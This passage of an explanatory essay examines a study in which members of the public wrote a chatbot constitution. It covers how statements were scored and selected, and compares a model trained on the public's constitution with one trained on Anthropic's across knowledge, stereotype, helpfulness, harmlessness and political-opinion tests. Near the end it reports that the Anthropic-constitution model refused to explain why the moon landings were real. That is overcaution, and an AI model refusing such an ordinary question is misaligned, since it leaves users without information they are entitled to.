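To select from these, the researchers sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns and multiplied the two groups' rates of agreement with each statement. A statement that 90% of one group and 85% of the other agree with scores 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765, while one with 99% and 60% agreement scores 0.594. The cut-off was about 0.72, so the second statement would be rejected even if the first group were twice as large as the other, in which case 86% of all participants would agree with it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes the process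 as a kind of majority rule. The scoring protects a large minority from being outvoted, but a principle that matters only to a few people still has little chance of being selected.

The researchers chose the cut-off so that the public constitution would contain 95 ideas, the same number as in the constitution written by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude chatbots. They did not base it on how much agreement a principle ought to need. About half of the concepts appeared in both constitutions. The public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often described what the chatbot should do than what it should avoid.

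The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions.

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge questions | 72.3% | 72.4% | Truth |
| School mathematics | 85.6% | 85.2% | Truth |
| Reliance on stereotypes when a question gives too little information | Lower in all nine categories | Higher | Whether answers go beyond the evidence |
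| Helpfulness, as judged by users | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 | Approval |
| Resemblance to Americans' political opinions | 2 to 3 points lower for every political group | Higher | Agreement |

The similar scores for knowledge and mathematics are unsurprising, since a principle such as "be impartial" contains no facts. The clearest improvement was the lower reliance on stereotypes. The reduction was relatively large for disability, which fits the public's emphasis on accessibility. But the researchers trained only one model on each constitution, so we don't know how much the scores would vary if they repeated the training.

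Users also compared how harmless the two models were, and the scores differed by 22 points, which was barely significant. On the researchers' scale, a gap that size means users preferred one model about 53% of the time. It isn't clear which one, because Huang and colleagues label the score "harmlessness" in one place and "harmfulness" in another.

A model can follow principles that people approve of without sharing their opinions. The model trained on the public's principles matched the public's political opinions less closely. The researchers think this is because the public had asked for impartiality, so the model more often declined to take sides. If they had judged the constitution by how closely the model's opinions matched those of Americans, they would have counted this as a failure, although it may be what the participants wanted.

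None of these tests directly measured whether the model followed its constitution, but the researchers found some examples that suggest it did. For instance, it explained why the evidence shows that the moon landings were real, whereas the other model refused to answer. *C3AI* (2025) noted that no one had yet investigated how closely such models follow a particular principle.

The experiment also pooled what participants wanted from a chatbot, not their causal models of what would bring it about. The baseline was a constitution that a company had assembled from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, so the experiment doesn't show whether a thousand people write a better specification than one person does. The researchers left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, such as between being as helpful as possible and avoiding harm. Resolving these conflicts depends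 partly on beliefs about what a response will cause, which nobody had asked the participants about.
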